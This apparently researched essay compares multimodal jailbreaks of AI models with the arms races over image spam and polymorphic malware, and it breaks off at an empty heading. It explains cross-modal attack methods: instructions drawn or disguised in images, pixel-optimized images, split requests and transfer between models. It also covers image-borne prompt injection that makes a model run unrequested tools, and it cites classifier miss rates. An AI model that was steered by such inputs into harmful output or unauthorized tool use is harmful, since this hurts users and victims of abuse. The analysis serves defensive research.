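# What the spam and malware arms races predict for multimodal jailbreak defense

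## Multimodal jailbreaks and four ways to defend against abuse

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, audio or video as well as text. Most well-known chatbots are now multimodal, so a user can send a photo of a leaking tap and ask what is wrong with it. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons or defrauding people. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should have blocked. A jailbreak is a cross-modal attack if the user puts all or part of the harmful request in a picture or recording.

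Computer security has faced attacks similar to multimodal jailbreaks before. Email spammers moved their sales text into images, where filters that searched for words could not find it. Virus writers produced polymorphic malware, whose visible code changes with each copy while its behavior stays the same. Defenders tried many remedies against both, and some stayed effective much longer than others. How far that history applies to AI models depends on how the attacks on models work.

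### How a picture reaches a language model

A language model does not operate on letters. It breaks text into short pieces called tokens, turns each piece into a vector (a long list of numbers), and computes its answer from the vectors. A picture has to arrive in the same form. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the usual arrangement. An encoder turns each kind of input into vectors; for images this is often a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into small squares and computes a vector for each. A fusion step combines the picture's vectors with those of the text, and a decoder, which is the language model proper, produces the answer from the combination. In symbols, with X₁ for the picture and X₂ for the text:

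Z₁ = E₁(X₁), Z₂ = E₂(X₂), Z = f(Z₁, Z₂), Y = g(Z)

Here the E's are the encoders, f is the fusion step, g is the decoder and Y is the answer. A recording goes through the same steps, but with an encoder for sound.

Fusion works only if the language model can use the picture's vectors. One common way to arrange this is contrastive learning, which *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains using CLIP, an OpenAI system that places images and text in one shared space. Training moves the vector for an image towards the vector for its caption and away from those for other captions, until a photograph of a dog is near the words "a dog". This lets a model answer questions about pictures. It also means that a request written in a picture can reach the decoder with much the same meaning as a typed one, even though refusal training may hardly have covered requests in images.

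The gap comes from the order in which developers build these systems. They usually start with a language model that already refuses harmful requests, then attach an image encoder through a module that maps image features into the language model's vector space. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the later training on images eroded refusals that the model had learned from text. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers usually do safety training on text. Because a model learns to refuse from examples, if nearly all of them are text, it may not refuse the same request when it comes in an image.

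Liu and colleagues tested this on 16 models. They collected image-and-text questions whose intent is clear only when the image and text are considered together, then used another model to rewrite each pair as a single sentence with the same meaning. The models often did worse on the pairs than on the sentences, though their scores on the sentences were also unimpressive.

In a larger experiment, however, moving harmful requests into images made the attacks less successful on average. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models the same harmful instructions in two forms, typed and drawn as text in an image. GPT-5 judged the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that draw real help with the harmful goal. Typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time and drawn ones 40.6%. Misreading explains a little of this gap, but with the misread cases removed, the rates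 were still 50.9% and 42.3%.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Wang and colleagues put every request in one of six framings, such as a story or an academic analysis, and the choice of framing alone could change the success rate by more than 40 percentage points. When typed requests can already get past refusals that easily, putting the instructions in a picture has less room to raise the success rate. Models also vary widely around the average. Switching between typed and drawn instructions changed the success rate by 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision), and by 0.8 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. So "refusal training carries over incompletely" accurately describes only some models.

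Adding an image does little by itself to help a jailbreak succeed. In the same experiments, a nature photograph or plain noise raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, while a picture of an authorization document raised it from 34.8% to 47.7%. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Harmful requests succeeded 1.3% of the time on their own, never with a harmless unrelated picture, and 28.4% of the time when carried by a purpose-built collage.

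### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Chen, Li and colleagues trace the word "jailbreak" to 2007, when owners of the first iPhone began removing Apple's restrictions from their own devices. In an AI jailbreak, the user likewise tries to get past the system's safeguards.

In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, an attachment or a photograph. The victim is usually the user who asked for a summary of that material. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment in which an altered image caused a model to operate tools, such as a calendar, that the user had never mentioned. Jailbreaks and prompt injection share many techniques, and an attacker could use the same altered picture for either, but they share fewer remedies. Suspending the account makes sense against a jailbreaker but is useless or even harmful when the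 account belongs to the victim.

### Three kinds of cross-modal attack

The simplest multimodal jailbreak puts readable text in an image, or speech in a recording, while the typed message looks harmless. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues tested the most basic version on five models with 313 harmful requests. It never succeeded on GPT-4o and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among the open-weight models, it succeeded 13% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B, 29% on Gemma-3-4B and 73% on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.

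Such figures are approximate. Jia and colleagues tried the same published attack on GPT-4o, with different requests and a different way of judging success, and got 9.7% where Chen, Dawoud and colleagues got zero. A low success rate for the plain version of an attack is also weak evidence about its variants. Disguising the text in the image, so that the model had to decode it, raised the success rate on GPT-4o from zero to more than 80%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate stayed at 2% or below.

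Researchers have studied audio far less than images and video. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involve images or video and nine involve audio. In the audio studies they review, spoken harmful requests succeed at high rates, and changes of language and accent raise the rates further, as one would expect if developers had trained refusals mainly on typed English.

To make an optimized image, the attacker computes changes to the pixel values that push the model towards a harmful answer. The image need not contain anything a person could read. Jain and colleagues write the general problem as a search for the change δ that makes harmful output most likely, with its size limited to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε so that the picture still looks ordinary. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports average success rates of 84% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 86% on InternVL3.5-8B and 98% on Gemma-3-12B, which are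 all open-weight models.

Optimization seems to have made a large difference on Qwen3-VL-8B, which is fairly guarded, and a smaller one on Gemma-3-12B, which was already easy to jailbreak. Wang and colleagues, who used no optimized images, averaged success rates of 20% on Qwen and 67% on Gemma, though the test sets differ, so the comparison is rough. Rates also fall when the standard for success is strict. Jia and colleagues counted only answers that were harmful, responsive and reasonably detailed, and under that rule five older optimization methods succeeded between 15% and 63% of the time on MiniGPT-4, an old model.

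The remaining kind splits the request so that no part looks harmful alone, and a filter that checks each part separately finds nothing to block. A photograph of a door key is harmless, and so is the question "How would I copy this?", but the combination may not be if the key belongs to a neighbor. Liu and colleagues state formally that the risk of the combination is not the sum of the picture's risk and the text's risk, even though both are low.

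Jia and colleagues tested a split-request attack alongside plain text in an image, with the same requests and the same judging, which makes their numbers easier to compare than most. The success rates, in percent, for five of their ten models were:

| Model | Text in an image | Split request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B (open-weight) | 28.3 | 44.3 |
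| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking (open-weight) | 51.3 | 43.1 |

Splitting the request helped the attacker on some models and hurt on others. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of attack. Wang and colleagues found the same with their own method, whose overall success rate ranged from 2.2% on GPT-5 to 78.4% on GLM-4.6V. The low figure shows that developers can build multimodal models that resist the published attacks fairly well, but the results are much less encouraging for the rest of the market. These are also mostly ready-made attacks. An adaptive attacker, who knows or can test the defense and changes the attack to suit it (by hand or with automated help), is likely to do better.

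### Whether an optimized image works on other models

Computing an optimized image requires access to a model's internals, which anyone has with an open-weight model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their main commercial models private, so an attacker must optimize the image on another model and hope it also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer, and the evidence about it has changed.

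The earlier results favored the defender. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) cites work in which image jailbreaks showed little or no transfer to other models, even when researchers optimized a single image on eight models at once. Text jailbreaks did transfer between models of the same suite, so the obstacle was specific to images.

By early 2026 some transfer had appeared. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) reached an average success rate of 32% on GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. But the same requests succeeded 20% of the time with no attack, perhaps because the researchers had removed the most harmful ones from this test, so the image added about 12 points. All three targets are also among their makers' small, cheap models.

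The highest recent figure measures misperception rather than jailbreaking. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that a model would describe a different scene from the one a person sees. They succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. An attack counted as a success if the model's description of the altered picture matched its description of an unrelated target picture. The researchers asked for nothing forbidden and had no refusals to overcome, so quoting the 77% as a jailbreak rate would be a mistake.

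Misperception may transfer between models so much better than jailbreaks because it only has to mislead the encoder, and encoders trained on similar pictures and captions produce similar vectors. A jailbreak must also stop the decoder from refusing, and developers train refusals in different ways. If that is right, private commercial models have some protection against transferred jailbreak images for now, but little against transferred misperception. This also weakens defenses that use one multimodal model to screen the pictures sent to another, because an attacker only has to make the screening model describe a picture wrongly, not jailbreak it.

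### Four families of defense

Content inspection means judging a message, file or prompt by what it contains. For a multimodal model, the developer runs a separate classifier over the text and the picture before the model answers.

Behavior monitoring judges a program or model by what it does when it runs, regardless of how an attack is packaged. For example, a phone may warn its owner that a flashlight app is trying to read the address book. Similarly, a model's developer can check an answer the model has produced, or an action it is about to take, however the request arrived.

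Reputation is a judgment of a sender, account or source based on its past conduct and verified identity. For example, a phone labels an incoming call "suspected spam" based on the number's history, not on what the caller says. AI developers can judge user accounts in the same way, but someone running an open-weight model at home has no account to judge.

An economic intervention raises an attacker's costs or cuts the attacker's revenue. Banks, for example, hide dye packs among their notes so that a robber who gets away is left with stained money that nobody will accept. For AI models, this could mean making each attack more expensive or its results harder to sell.

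Two error rates say how well any defense that flags things is doing:

miss rate = attacks let through ÷ all attacks

false positive rate = legitimate items flagged ÷ all legitimate items

Suppose a filter receives 100 attacks and 10,000 honest requests. It lets 10 of the attacks through and flags 100 of the honest requests, so its miss rate is 10% and its false positive rate is 1%. More than half of the 190 requests it flags are honest because the base rate, the share of all traffic that is malicious, is low. When attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate affects many innocent people.

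A defense's miss rate depends on the attack, so quoting the rate for one attack as the defense's overall performance would mislead a buyer. Jia and colleagues put Llama Guard 4, an openly available safety classifier, in front of GPT-4o. The success rate of split requests fell from 12.9% to 1.3%, so the classifier missed about 10% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The success rate of disguised text in images barely changed, from 56.6% to 55.7%, which makes the miss rate about 98%.

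A low miss rate means little without the rate at which a filter blocks harmless requests, since a filter could miss no attacks by blocking everything. Liu and colleagues included 296 harmless image-and-text pairs with alarming surface features, such as violent idioms or scenes from games. Among the models they tested, those with better safety scores often refused more of these harmless requests. Some of a model's safety score on a benchmark may therefore reflect a general tendency to refuse.

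The defenses that lasted against spam and malware offer evidence about which would last for multimodal models. Some people would inspect content in every modality, so that no input goes unread. Others argue that attackers can always disguise an attack in a new way, so it is better to watch what the model does. A third group would judge the sender, and a fourth would make attacks unprofitable and worry less about stopping each one. A fifth view is that spam and malware are poor guides here, because a defense that beat them may fail on a model for reasons that neither contest could have revealed.

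## How spam moved from disguised text to images, and why image spam declined

Spammers turned to images because filters had become good at detecting spam in text. The first filters looked for particular words, so spammers misspelled them. SpamAssassin, a free filter that many mail servers use, then gained rules to catch the misspellings, such as one for "Viagra" with its letters swapped or doubled. Each rule adds points if a message has a particular feature, and the filter marks a message as spam if it scores more than 5 points.

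Statistical filters need no hand-written rules. They learn from old mail how much more often each word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, then multiply the ratios together:

odds that a message is spam = odds before reading it × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here r₁ is the ratio for the first word, r₂ for the second, and so on. If the odds start out even and "refinance" is 50 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, a message containing it has 50 to 1 odds of being spam. If the spammer adds six innocent words, each half as common in spam as in legitimate mail, the odds drop to 50 ÷ 64, slightly below even, and the message may get through. Misspelling a word also works against these filters, because a word that is new to the filter has no ratio, but it only works briefly. A misspelling that only spammers use soon gets a very high ratio.

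*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) measured how long spammers' tricks for evading filters lasted by running six releases of SpamAssassin, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages. The paper cites earlier research that found that, from 2002, spammers were disguising words to beat statistical filters. In 2003, spammers began breaking up words with formatting code. This trick was already declining when SpamAssassin added rules against it in 2004, and it continued to fade afterward. Subject lines in all capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1% after SpamAssassin began checking for them. A few tricks survived detection. Illegal characters in the subject line, for example, rose from 1% of spam to 5%.

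### The first pictures

Spammers put the whole message in a picture, which left word filters no text to check. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *The rise and rise of image-based spam*, says this was the first trick in the catalog of spammers' methods he began in January 2003. Since 2002, SpamAssassin's users had been discussing character recognition, which converts the text in a picture into ordinary text. At first, spammers usually put the picture on a website, and the recipient's mail program fetched it. When mail programs began blocking remote pictures by default, spammers attached the pictures instead.

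A filter can easily recognize an attached picture if every recipient gets the same one. It computes a hash, a short code derived from the file, and compares it with the hashes of known spam. Eugene Kaspersky, founder of the antivirus company Kaspersky, writes in his 2012 essay *Wham, Spam, Thank You Ma'am* that this worked well until spammers wrote programs that altered each copy slightly. Changing a single pixel is enough to change the hash. In Internet News's *Image-based Spam on the Rise* (2006), a researcher at the security firm CipherTrust said that by mid-2006 the underground market offered software that could make such changes to millions of messages an hour.

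### The tricks of 2006

In January 2006, Graham-Cumming added two new tricks to his catalog. In the first, the email was mostly ordinary text, but spammers replaced one letter in each risky word with a tiny picture of that letter. A word filter looking for "Ambien" found only "A" and "bien". Within a couple of months, developers had announced character-recognition plug-ins for SpamAssassin. But reading a single letter helps only if the filter also works out where it belongs in the word. Legitimate emails rarely have pictures of single letters inside their words, so a filter could instead treat the pictures as suspicious.

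In the second trick, spammers cut one picture into random rectangles and used the email's layout code to reassemble them on screen. Each piece held only fragments of letters. A filter can use the same layout code to reassemble the picture and read it, but this takes more computing.

Around the same time, spammers began drawing random lines across their text and speckling the background. The noise confused character recognition, and the speckles also gave each copy a new hash. Filter makers responded by relying less on reading the words. Graham-Cumming lists other features they checked, such as a picture's color palette, its compression ratio and whether it was animated. Kaspersky says that full character recognition never caught on in commercial filters, because it worked badly on noisy images and used too much computing power. His company's filter cleaned up the picture, traced the outlines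 of the objects in it, checked whether they were laid out like text, and compared the result with a database that about 30 analysts kept up to date. This took 10 to 40 milliseconds per picture.

Some spammers used fonts so distorted that people could hardly read them. The fonts soon disappeared, and Graham-Cumming assumes that they didn't sell anything. Spammers could add only as much noise as customers would tolerate. Someone attacking a multimodal model doesn't have that limit, because only the model has to be able to read the disguised text, as in Chen, Dawoud and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o.

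In August 2006, spammers began sending animated images. One frame showed the advertisement for as long as ten minutes, while decoy frames of pure noise appeared for milliseconds before and after it. A filter that examined a decoy frame missed the advertisement. The simple fix was to read the frame displayed longest. Some spammers used the decoys to flash the word "BUY" for a hundredth of a second, apparently hoping for a subliminal effect.

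Spammers then split the advertisement across several frames with transparent backgrounds. In the most elaborate version, they divided the text's pixels at random between two frames, so neither a person nor a machine could read either frame alone. The developers of a SpamAssassin plug-in reported that it could merge the frames and read the result. The mail program had to assemble the picture for the recipient, so a filter could assemble it too.

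Many of these disguises also made spam easier to spot. Legitimate email, for example, rarely contains an animated image with one frame that lasts ten minutes and several that last a tenth of a second. Graham-Cumming warned that spammers could use disguises so heavily that filters would catch them by detecting the disguise alone, as had already happened with text.

### How much spam was image spam

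Security companies counted only the spam that reached their own customers and traps, and their figures often disagree, but they agree that image spam grew very quickly. IronPort, an email security company, put image spam at 1% of all spam in June 2005. For June 2006, Internet News quotes IronPort's figure as 12%, while Graham-Cumming gives it as 16%. By late July the company's figure was 21%, according to United Press International's *Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam* (2006). Growth over a few weeks may explain some of the spread, but it cannot explain two figures for the same month. At a conference that autumn, one large filtering provider said that 20–40% was typical, with peaks of 95% on some days.

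The height of the peak is also uncertain. Symantec, another security company, measured image spam at more than 45% around December 16, 2006, and 35% later that month, according to Computerworld's *Spammers quick to "captcha" through use of images*. Symantec's next report gave a high of 45% and a level of 30% at the end of January, according to Exchangepedia's *Symantec's State of Spam report* (2007). But in June, Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007) put the January peak at nearly 52%. Kaspersky says image spam reached 40%, and IBM says it was more than 40% for the winter as a whole. Since a single-day peak is higher than a season's average, most of the evidence fits a level of about 40% with higher peaks.

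The decline is easier to follow because Symantec published a figure almost every month. The June figure comes from Symantec's July issue, the July figure from ITWeb's *Spammers are changing tack* (2007), and the last two from eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust*.

| 2007 | Image spam as a share of all spam |
|---|---|
| January (peak) | nearly 52% |
| March | 37% |
| April | 27% |
| May | 16% |
| June | 14.5% |
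| Mid-July (low point) | 8% |
| August | 10% |
| September | 7% |

Public discussion lagged behind the data. In *Image Spam*, published on May 22, 2007, the security writer Bruce Schneier recommended and quoted an article that predicted a further rise in image spam. The article cited a Symantec director as saying that image spam made up as much as 40% of all email. In Symantec's own data, image spam averaged 16% of spam that month.

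### How well a filter coped with obscured text

In *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (2007), Biggio, Fumera and colleagues tested how much the disguises helped. They took 1,779 spam emails with images that they had received between July 2006 and February 2007, and replaced each image with their own, a clean advertisement full of words on the filter's list, such as "stock". They then obscured the advertisement in three ways: random colors in the text and background, letters shifted up and down over colored shapes, and background-colored lines cutting through the letters. They applied each method at ten strengths, and people could still read the text at the strongest.

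SpamAssassin used a simple character-recognition plug-in, which added 3 points to an email's spam score if it found a listed word in a picture. The plug-in caught every undistorted picture. With the distortions at full strength, it caught none of the pictures with random colors or cutting lines, but about 66% of those with shifted letters.

The filter as a whole did much better, catching 75–90% of the spam with its statistical classifier and internet lookups switched on, even when the plug-in read nothing. Although the spammers had hidden their words, the filter could still detect spam from the rest of the email. For example, the lookups check whether the sender is on a blocklist and whether other people have reported the same message.

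The researchers also tested the original pictures, adding 253 emails that had more than one picture. The plug-in raised the share of these emails that the filter caught from 80.8% to 86.8%, removing almost a third of the misses. With the classifier and lookups switched off, the plug-in raised the share caught from 31.6% to 41.3%.

These conditions favored the filter, because the researchers had trained the classifier on earlier spam from the same mailboxes. They do not report a false positive rate. The result also depends on how much information the filter has besides the picture. An email has a sender, a delivery route and usually some text. A jailbreaker may send a model only a picture and an innocent question, so a filter that misreads the picture has little other evidence to use.

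### Why image spam declined

Symantec found that spam remained at about 65% of all email in May 2007, while the share of spam that used images was falling sharply. Spammers were therefore changing format rather than giving up, so an explanation of the decline has to cover both why they switched and why they did so within a few months.

Filter companies attributed the decline of image spam to better filters, and the order of events supports this explanation. In April 2007, Patrizio reported in *Spammers Find New Ways Around Filters* that products for analyzing attached pictures were just reaching the market when spammers began moving their pictures to a free image-hosting site. Image filters had no attachment to examine when an email linked to a hosted picture. Spammers could also drop the noise that had made their advertisements harder to read and add the logos of well-known brokers.

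In June, spammers began putting the pictures in PDF files. One such campaign targeted more than 30 million people in ten days, by Symantec's count. In eWeek's *Has Pump-and-Dump Spam Been Dumped?*, a consultant at the security company Sophos said that filter makers' work on image spam had pushed some scammers to use PDFs. By the end of the year, Google's *1 billion messages not served* (2007) described spammers moving from images to PDFs and then to documents and spreadsheets. These repeated changes of file format suggest that the old pictures were no longer getting through.

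The SpamAssassin releases support the same conclusion. Calais Guerra and colleagues checked which release's rules best matched each message. The January 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Spammers seem to have dropped many of their 2006 habits soon after SpamAssassin added rules for them. This is only indirect evidence about images, because the rules also covered many other features.

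There are two problems with crediting the decline entirely to filters. First, Biggio and colleagues' filter caught most image spam from the boom, even without reading the pictures, so good filters existed before the decline. Second, Kaspersky, who sells filters and would benefit from crediting them, says they remained worse at catching image spam than text spam. If he is right, spammers went back to the format that filters caught more often.

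Image spam may have declined because the messages were so large. IronPort said in 2006 that image spam was more than seven times as large as text spam. Symantec's later figures, reported in Help Net Security's *Spam statistics*, show a similar gap. In those figures, 84% of image spam was between 10 and 50 kilobytes, while by the winter of 2007–08 most spam of all kinds was between 2 and 5 kilobytes. A spammer with limited sending capacity could therefore send at least seven text messages in place of one image.

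Suppose a spammer can send either seven text messages or one image, and filters miss 2% of text spam and 20% of image spam. If the spammer sends the seven text messages, an average of 0.14 would get through, compared with 0.20 for the image, so the image is the better choice. If better filters halve the miss rate for images to 10%, an image is still five times as likely to get through as a single text message, but the seven text messages become the better choice. So a modest improvement in filters could have ended image spam even though image filters never caught up with text filters.

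File size alone can't explain why image spam declined when it did, because images were just as large in 2006, when image spam was booming. Some spammers also moved to PDFs with images inside, even though those files were large too.

Kaspersky's own explanation is that spam had become easier and faster to send. By 2012, he says, 90% of spam came from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that are hard to block because their addresses keep changing. Internet connections had also become much faster. Sending more plain text was therefore less trouble than designing elaborate pictures.

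The dates don't fit this explanation for the collapse. IronPort found that botnets were already sending more than 80% of spam in June 2006, when image spam was growing. Faster connections should also have helped large messages more than small ones, and Kaspersky partly concedes this when he says conditions looked perfect for image spam. His account better explains why image spam stayed rare afterwards, since plain text was so easy to send in bulk that few spammers had much reason to go back to images.

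The US government also cracked down on stock spam. Most image spam promoted cheap stocks, which the spammers had bought beforehand and sold once the price rose. On March 8, 2007, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspended trading in 35 companies whose stocks spammers had been promoting, as its enforcement director Linda Chatman Thomsen announced in *Remarks at "Operation Spamalot" Press Conference* (2007). The SEC later cited a private report that credited the agency with a 30% fall in stock spam, according to Help Net Security's *SEC's Anti-Spam Initiative causes reduction in financial spam*.

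The timing fits, but the effect looks too small to explain the drop. Even if all image spam had been stock spam and 30% of it had vanished after March, image spam's share would have fallen only from 37% to about 29%, and by May it was 16%. The PDF campaign in June also promoted stocks, so at least some of the scammers were still in business and had only changed the format.

Better filters are therefore the most likely reason image spam collapsed in 2007. Image files are large, so even a small loss of effectiveness probably mattered a great deal. Bulk text spam was cheap to send, which probably kept image spam from recovering. The evidence is limited, since most of it comes from companies that were selling filters.

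Better data could distinguish between these explanations. Monthly miss rates for image and text spam at the same email provider would show whether filters improved before spammers switched. Figures for image spam that promoted drugs would test the SEC's role, because suspending trading in a stock doesn't affect drug sellers. Figures for linked images would test the role of message size, since they look like image spam but keep the email small. If size was the main problem, linked images should have become common after attached ones disappeared. Symantec did see more of them in the spring of 2007, but didn't report how many there were or how long they lasted.

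### Later returns, and QR codes

Image spam came back several times on a smaller scale. IBM measured it at 13.5% of spam for a week in October 2008 and 13% for a week in April 2009. Kaspersky put it at 6–7% in 2012. A large wave advertising medical products began on December 5, 2013, continued almost daily until December 16, and resumed on December 23.

IBM's analysts were surprised by how crude the returning image spam was. Spammers in 2006 had altered every copy of an image, but the new spammers used the same picture for six days on average, so a simple hash would have identified it. They also put faint text below the picture, often from Wikipedia, to help the message get past statistical filters. IBM guessed that the spammers expected filters to be unprepared for image spam after five years with little of it. If that guess is right, a defense has to stay in place long after the attack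 it was built for becomes rare.

Criminals now use the tactic mostly for phishing, in which they pose as someone trustworthy to steal passwords or money. The email contains a QR code, which a phone's camera converts into a web link. *ALFA* (2026), a paper on malicious QR codes, explains that a filter that looks only for links written as text will miss the link. The victim also tends to open it on a personal phone, outside the employer's protections.

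A QR code is easier for a filter to handle than a noisy advertisement. It must be clear enough for a phone to decode, so a filter can usually decode it too and then check an ordinary link. The hard part is finding the code, which is often inside an attached document.

QR-code phishing grew for most of 2025. In the spring, APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, reported that criminals were sending millions of emails with QR codes every day (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2025*). The security company Mimecast found 635,672 different malicious QR codes in the second quarter and 716,306 in the third (APWG, *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025*). QR-code phishing then fell by 9% in the fourth quarter (APWG, *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025*).

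QR-code phishing surged in 2026 and then fell back. Microsoft detected 7.6 million QR-code attacks in January, 18.7 million in March and 8.3 million in June (*Email threat landscape*, 2026). Even in March, QR codes appeared in only about 0.7% of the 2.6 billion phishing emails it detected, so they have never come close to the share that image spam had in early 2007. Microsoft's March figure was about 600,000 a day, well below the "millions" a day that APWG reported a year earlier. The two organizations see different parts of the world's email, so their totals are hard to compare.

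The criminals kept changing the container, as spammers had in 2007. PDFs held 79% of the QR codes in April but 58% in June, while Word documents' share rose to 40%. Codes placed directly in the body of the email more than quadrupled in March, to 5% of QR-code attacks, and then almost vanished.

Some phishers instead use SVG files, which store a picture as written instructions and can include code that runs when someone opens the file in a browser. In February 2026, one campaign sent 1.2 million emails with SVG attachments to more than 53,000 organizations in three days. Opening the file led to a fake security check and then to a fake sign-in page. SVG files made up 23% of malicious attachments in July 2025 but about 7% by the second quarter of 2026.

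Microsoft links the fall in QR-code phishing to its action in March against Tycoon2FA, a service that rented phishing tools to other criminals. That can explain only part of the fall. About 20% of QR-code campaigns led to Tycoon2FA's sites in March and 14% in June. If those campaigns were of average size, the service accounts for roughly a quarter of the drop. Some of its customers may have quit or moved to other methods, but most of the decline came from attacks that led elsewhere. As with the SEC in 2007, Microsoft is reporting the success of its own action, and other things were changing at the same time.

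QR-code phishing declined again between July and September 2026, even though Microsoft saw total phishing emails increase by 41% from August to September, according to THE Journal's *Phishing Threats Totaled 7.3 Billion in Q3 2026* (2026). Criminals evidently preferred other methods. Mail providers would still be taking a risk if they stopped decoding QR codes, since criminals may be using them less partly because filters now read them.

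## How self-rewriting malware defeated signatures, and what detected it

Spammers altered each copy of an image so that no stored hash would match it. Virus writers had been using the same idea since the late 1980s. In the 1990s, antivirus companies found an effective way to detect these viruses by running a suspicious program in a simulated computer and searching the code it turned into.

### Signatures and encrypted viruses

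A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. The first viruses made identical copies, so they were easy to find. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) explains how early scanners did this. A researcher studied each new virus and picked out a sequence of bytes, called a signature, that appeared in every copy of the virus and nowhere else. The scanner then searched every program on the computer for every known signature.

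Searching whole files was slow on the computers of the time, so scanner makers took shortcuts. Most viruses sat at the start or end of the infected program, and almost all were smaller than 4 kilobytes. A scanner could therefore skip the middle and read less than 8 kilobytes of each file.

Virus writers responded with encryption. *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* (Beaucamps, 2007) dates the first encrypted virus, Cascade, to 1988. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body, which does the infecting, and a short decryption routine, which unscrambles it when the program runs. Most used a new key for each copy, so the body looked different every time.

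Suppose the body is the sentence "FEED THE CAT" and the encryption shifts each letter along the alphabet. Two copies might look like this:

- Shift each letter back by 1: GFFE UIF DBU
- Shift each letter back by 2: HGGF VJG ECV

A scanner searching for "FEED THE CAT" would miss both copies. But both contain "Shift each letter back by", so the scanner can search for that. Antivirus researchers did the same with real decryption routines, most of which had at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes.

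A signature that short can also appear in a harmless program, which raises the false positive rate. Scanner makers therefore added a second check. When the scanner found a suspicious routine, it tried several simple decryption methods on the bytes to see whether any of them revealed a known virus. This often worked, because most virus writers used weak encryption.

### Polymorphic viruses

A polymorphic virus changes the decryption routine too. It carries a mutation engine, which writes a new routine for each copy, using different instructions to get the same result. In the toy example, the two copies might become:

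- Replace every letter with the one before it: GFFE UIF DBU
- Go back two places in the alphabet each time: HGGF VJG ECV

The two copies no longer share a phrase that a scanner could search for, but following the instructions in either one still produces "FEED THE CAT".

Beaucamps dates the first polymorphic viruses to 1990. By 1992, virus writers were sharing engines that others could attach to their own viruses. The best known was the Mutation Engine, by a writer who called himself Dark Avenger. According to Nachenberg, some engines could produce "billions of billions of billions" of different routines, too many to list. Researchers instead wrote a detector for each engine, which looked for the kind of code that engine tended to produce. These detectors took a lot of skilled work, slowed the scanner down and sometimes mistook legitimate programs for viruses.

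In tests that Ször and Ferrie recall in *Hunting For Metamorphic*, most scanners also missed some files infected through the Mutation Engine, and a few missed as many as 10%. They point out that a 10% miss rate can grow to 100% on a single computer. Suppose a virus infects 100 programs, and the owner replaces the 90 that the scanner finds with clean backups. The virus spreads again from the other ten, and the scanner misses nine of the 90 new infections. After 22 rounds, about 90 of the 100 programs contain a virus that the scanner can't find. Jailbreaks don't copy themselves, but people can share one that works, so a small miss rate could grow into a large problem there too.

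### Generic decryption

The technique that brought polymorphic viruses under control is called generic decryption. Beaucamps credits Eugene Kaspersky with working out its basis in 1992, and Nachenberg says several companies added it to their scanners in the two years before his article. It works as follows:

1. The scanner loads the suspect program into a simulated computer, where it can do no damage.
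2. The simulated computer runs the program from its first instruction. If the program is infected, the virus's decryption routine usually starts almost at once and begins to unscramble the body.
3. At regular intervals, the scanner searches the parts of the simulated memory that the program has changed, looking for signatures.
4. If the scanner finds a signature, it reports the virus by name. If it reaches a set limit without finding one, it treats the program as clean.

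This works because the virus has to decrypt its body before running it, and the decrypted body is the same in every copy. The strength of the encryption hardly matters, since the virus carries its own key. In the toy example, the scanner follows whatever instructions it finds, then searches the result for "FEED THE CAT".

Scanners therefore still identified viruses by their signatures. Running the program exposed constant code to match, and the scanner made fewer mistakes because it could compare the whole virus body. Nachenberg says virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate mutation engine, while generic decryption let a researcher add detection for the resulting viruses in minutes or hours.

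The hard part was deciding how long to run each program. Nachenberg estimates that five minutes would be enough to catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but at that rate, checking 2,000 programs would take about a week. If the scanner stopped after 15 instructions, a virus could evade detection by starting with instructions that do nothing. Most programs are clean, and clean programs take the longest to check because the scanner never finds a match and so can't stop early.

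No perfect limit exists. Nachenberg compares the problem to Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will finish running. Fred Cohen, who pioneered the study of computer viruses, similarly proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a program is a virus.

Virus writers exploited the limit. Beaucamps describes viruses that ran pointless loops until the scanner stopped simulating them, and others that used unusual instructions the simulated processor might not support. Some viruses decrypted themselves only on random runs, which also slowed their spread because they couldn't spread while encrypted.

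### Metamorphic viruses

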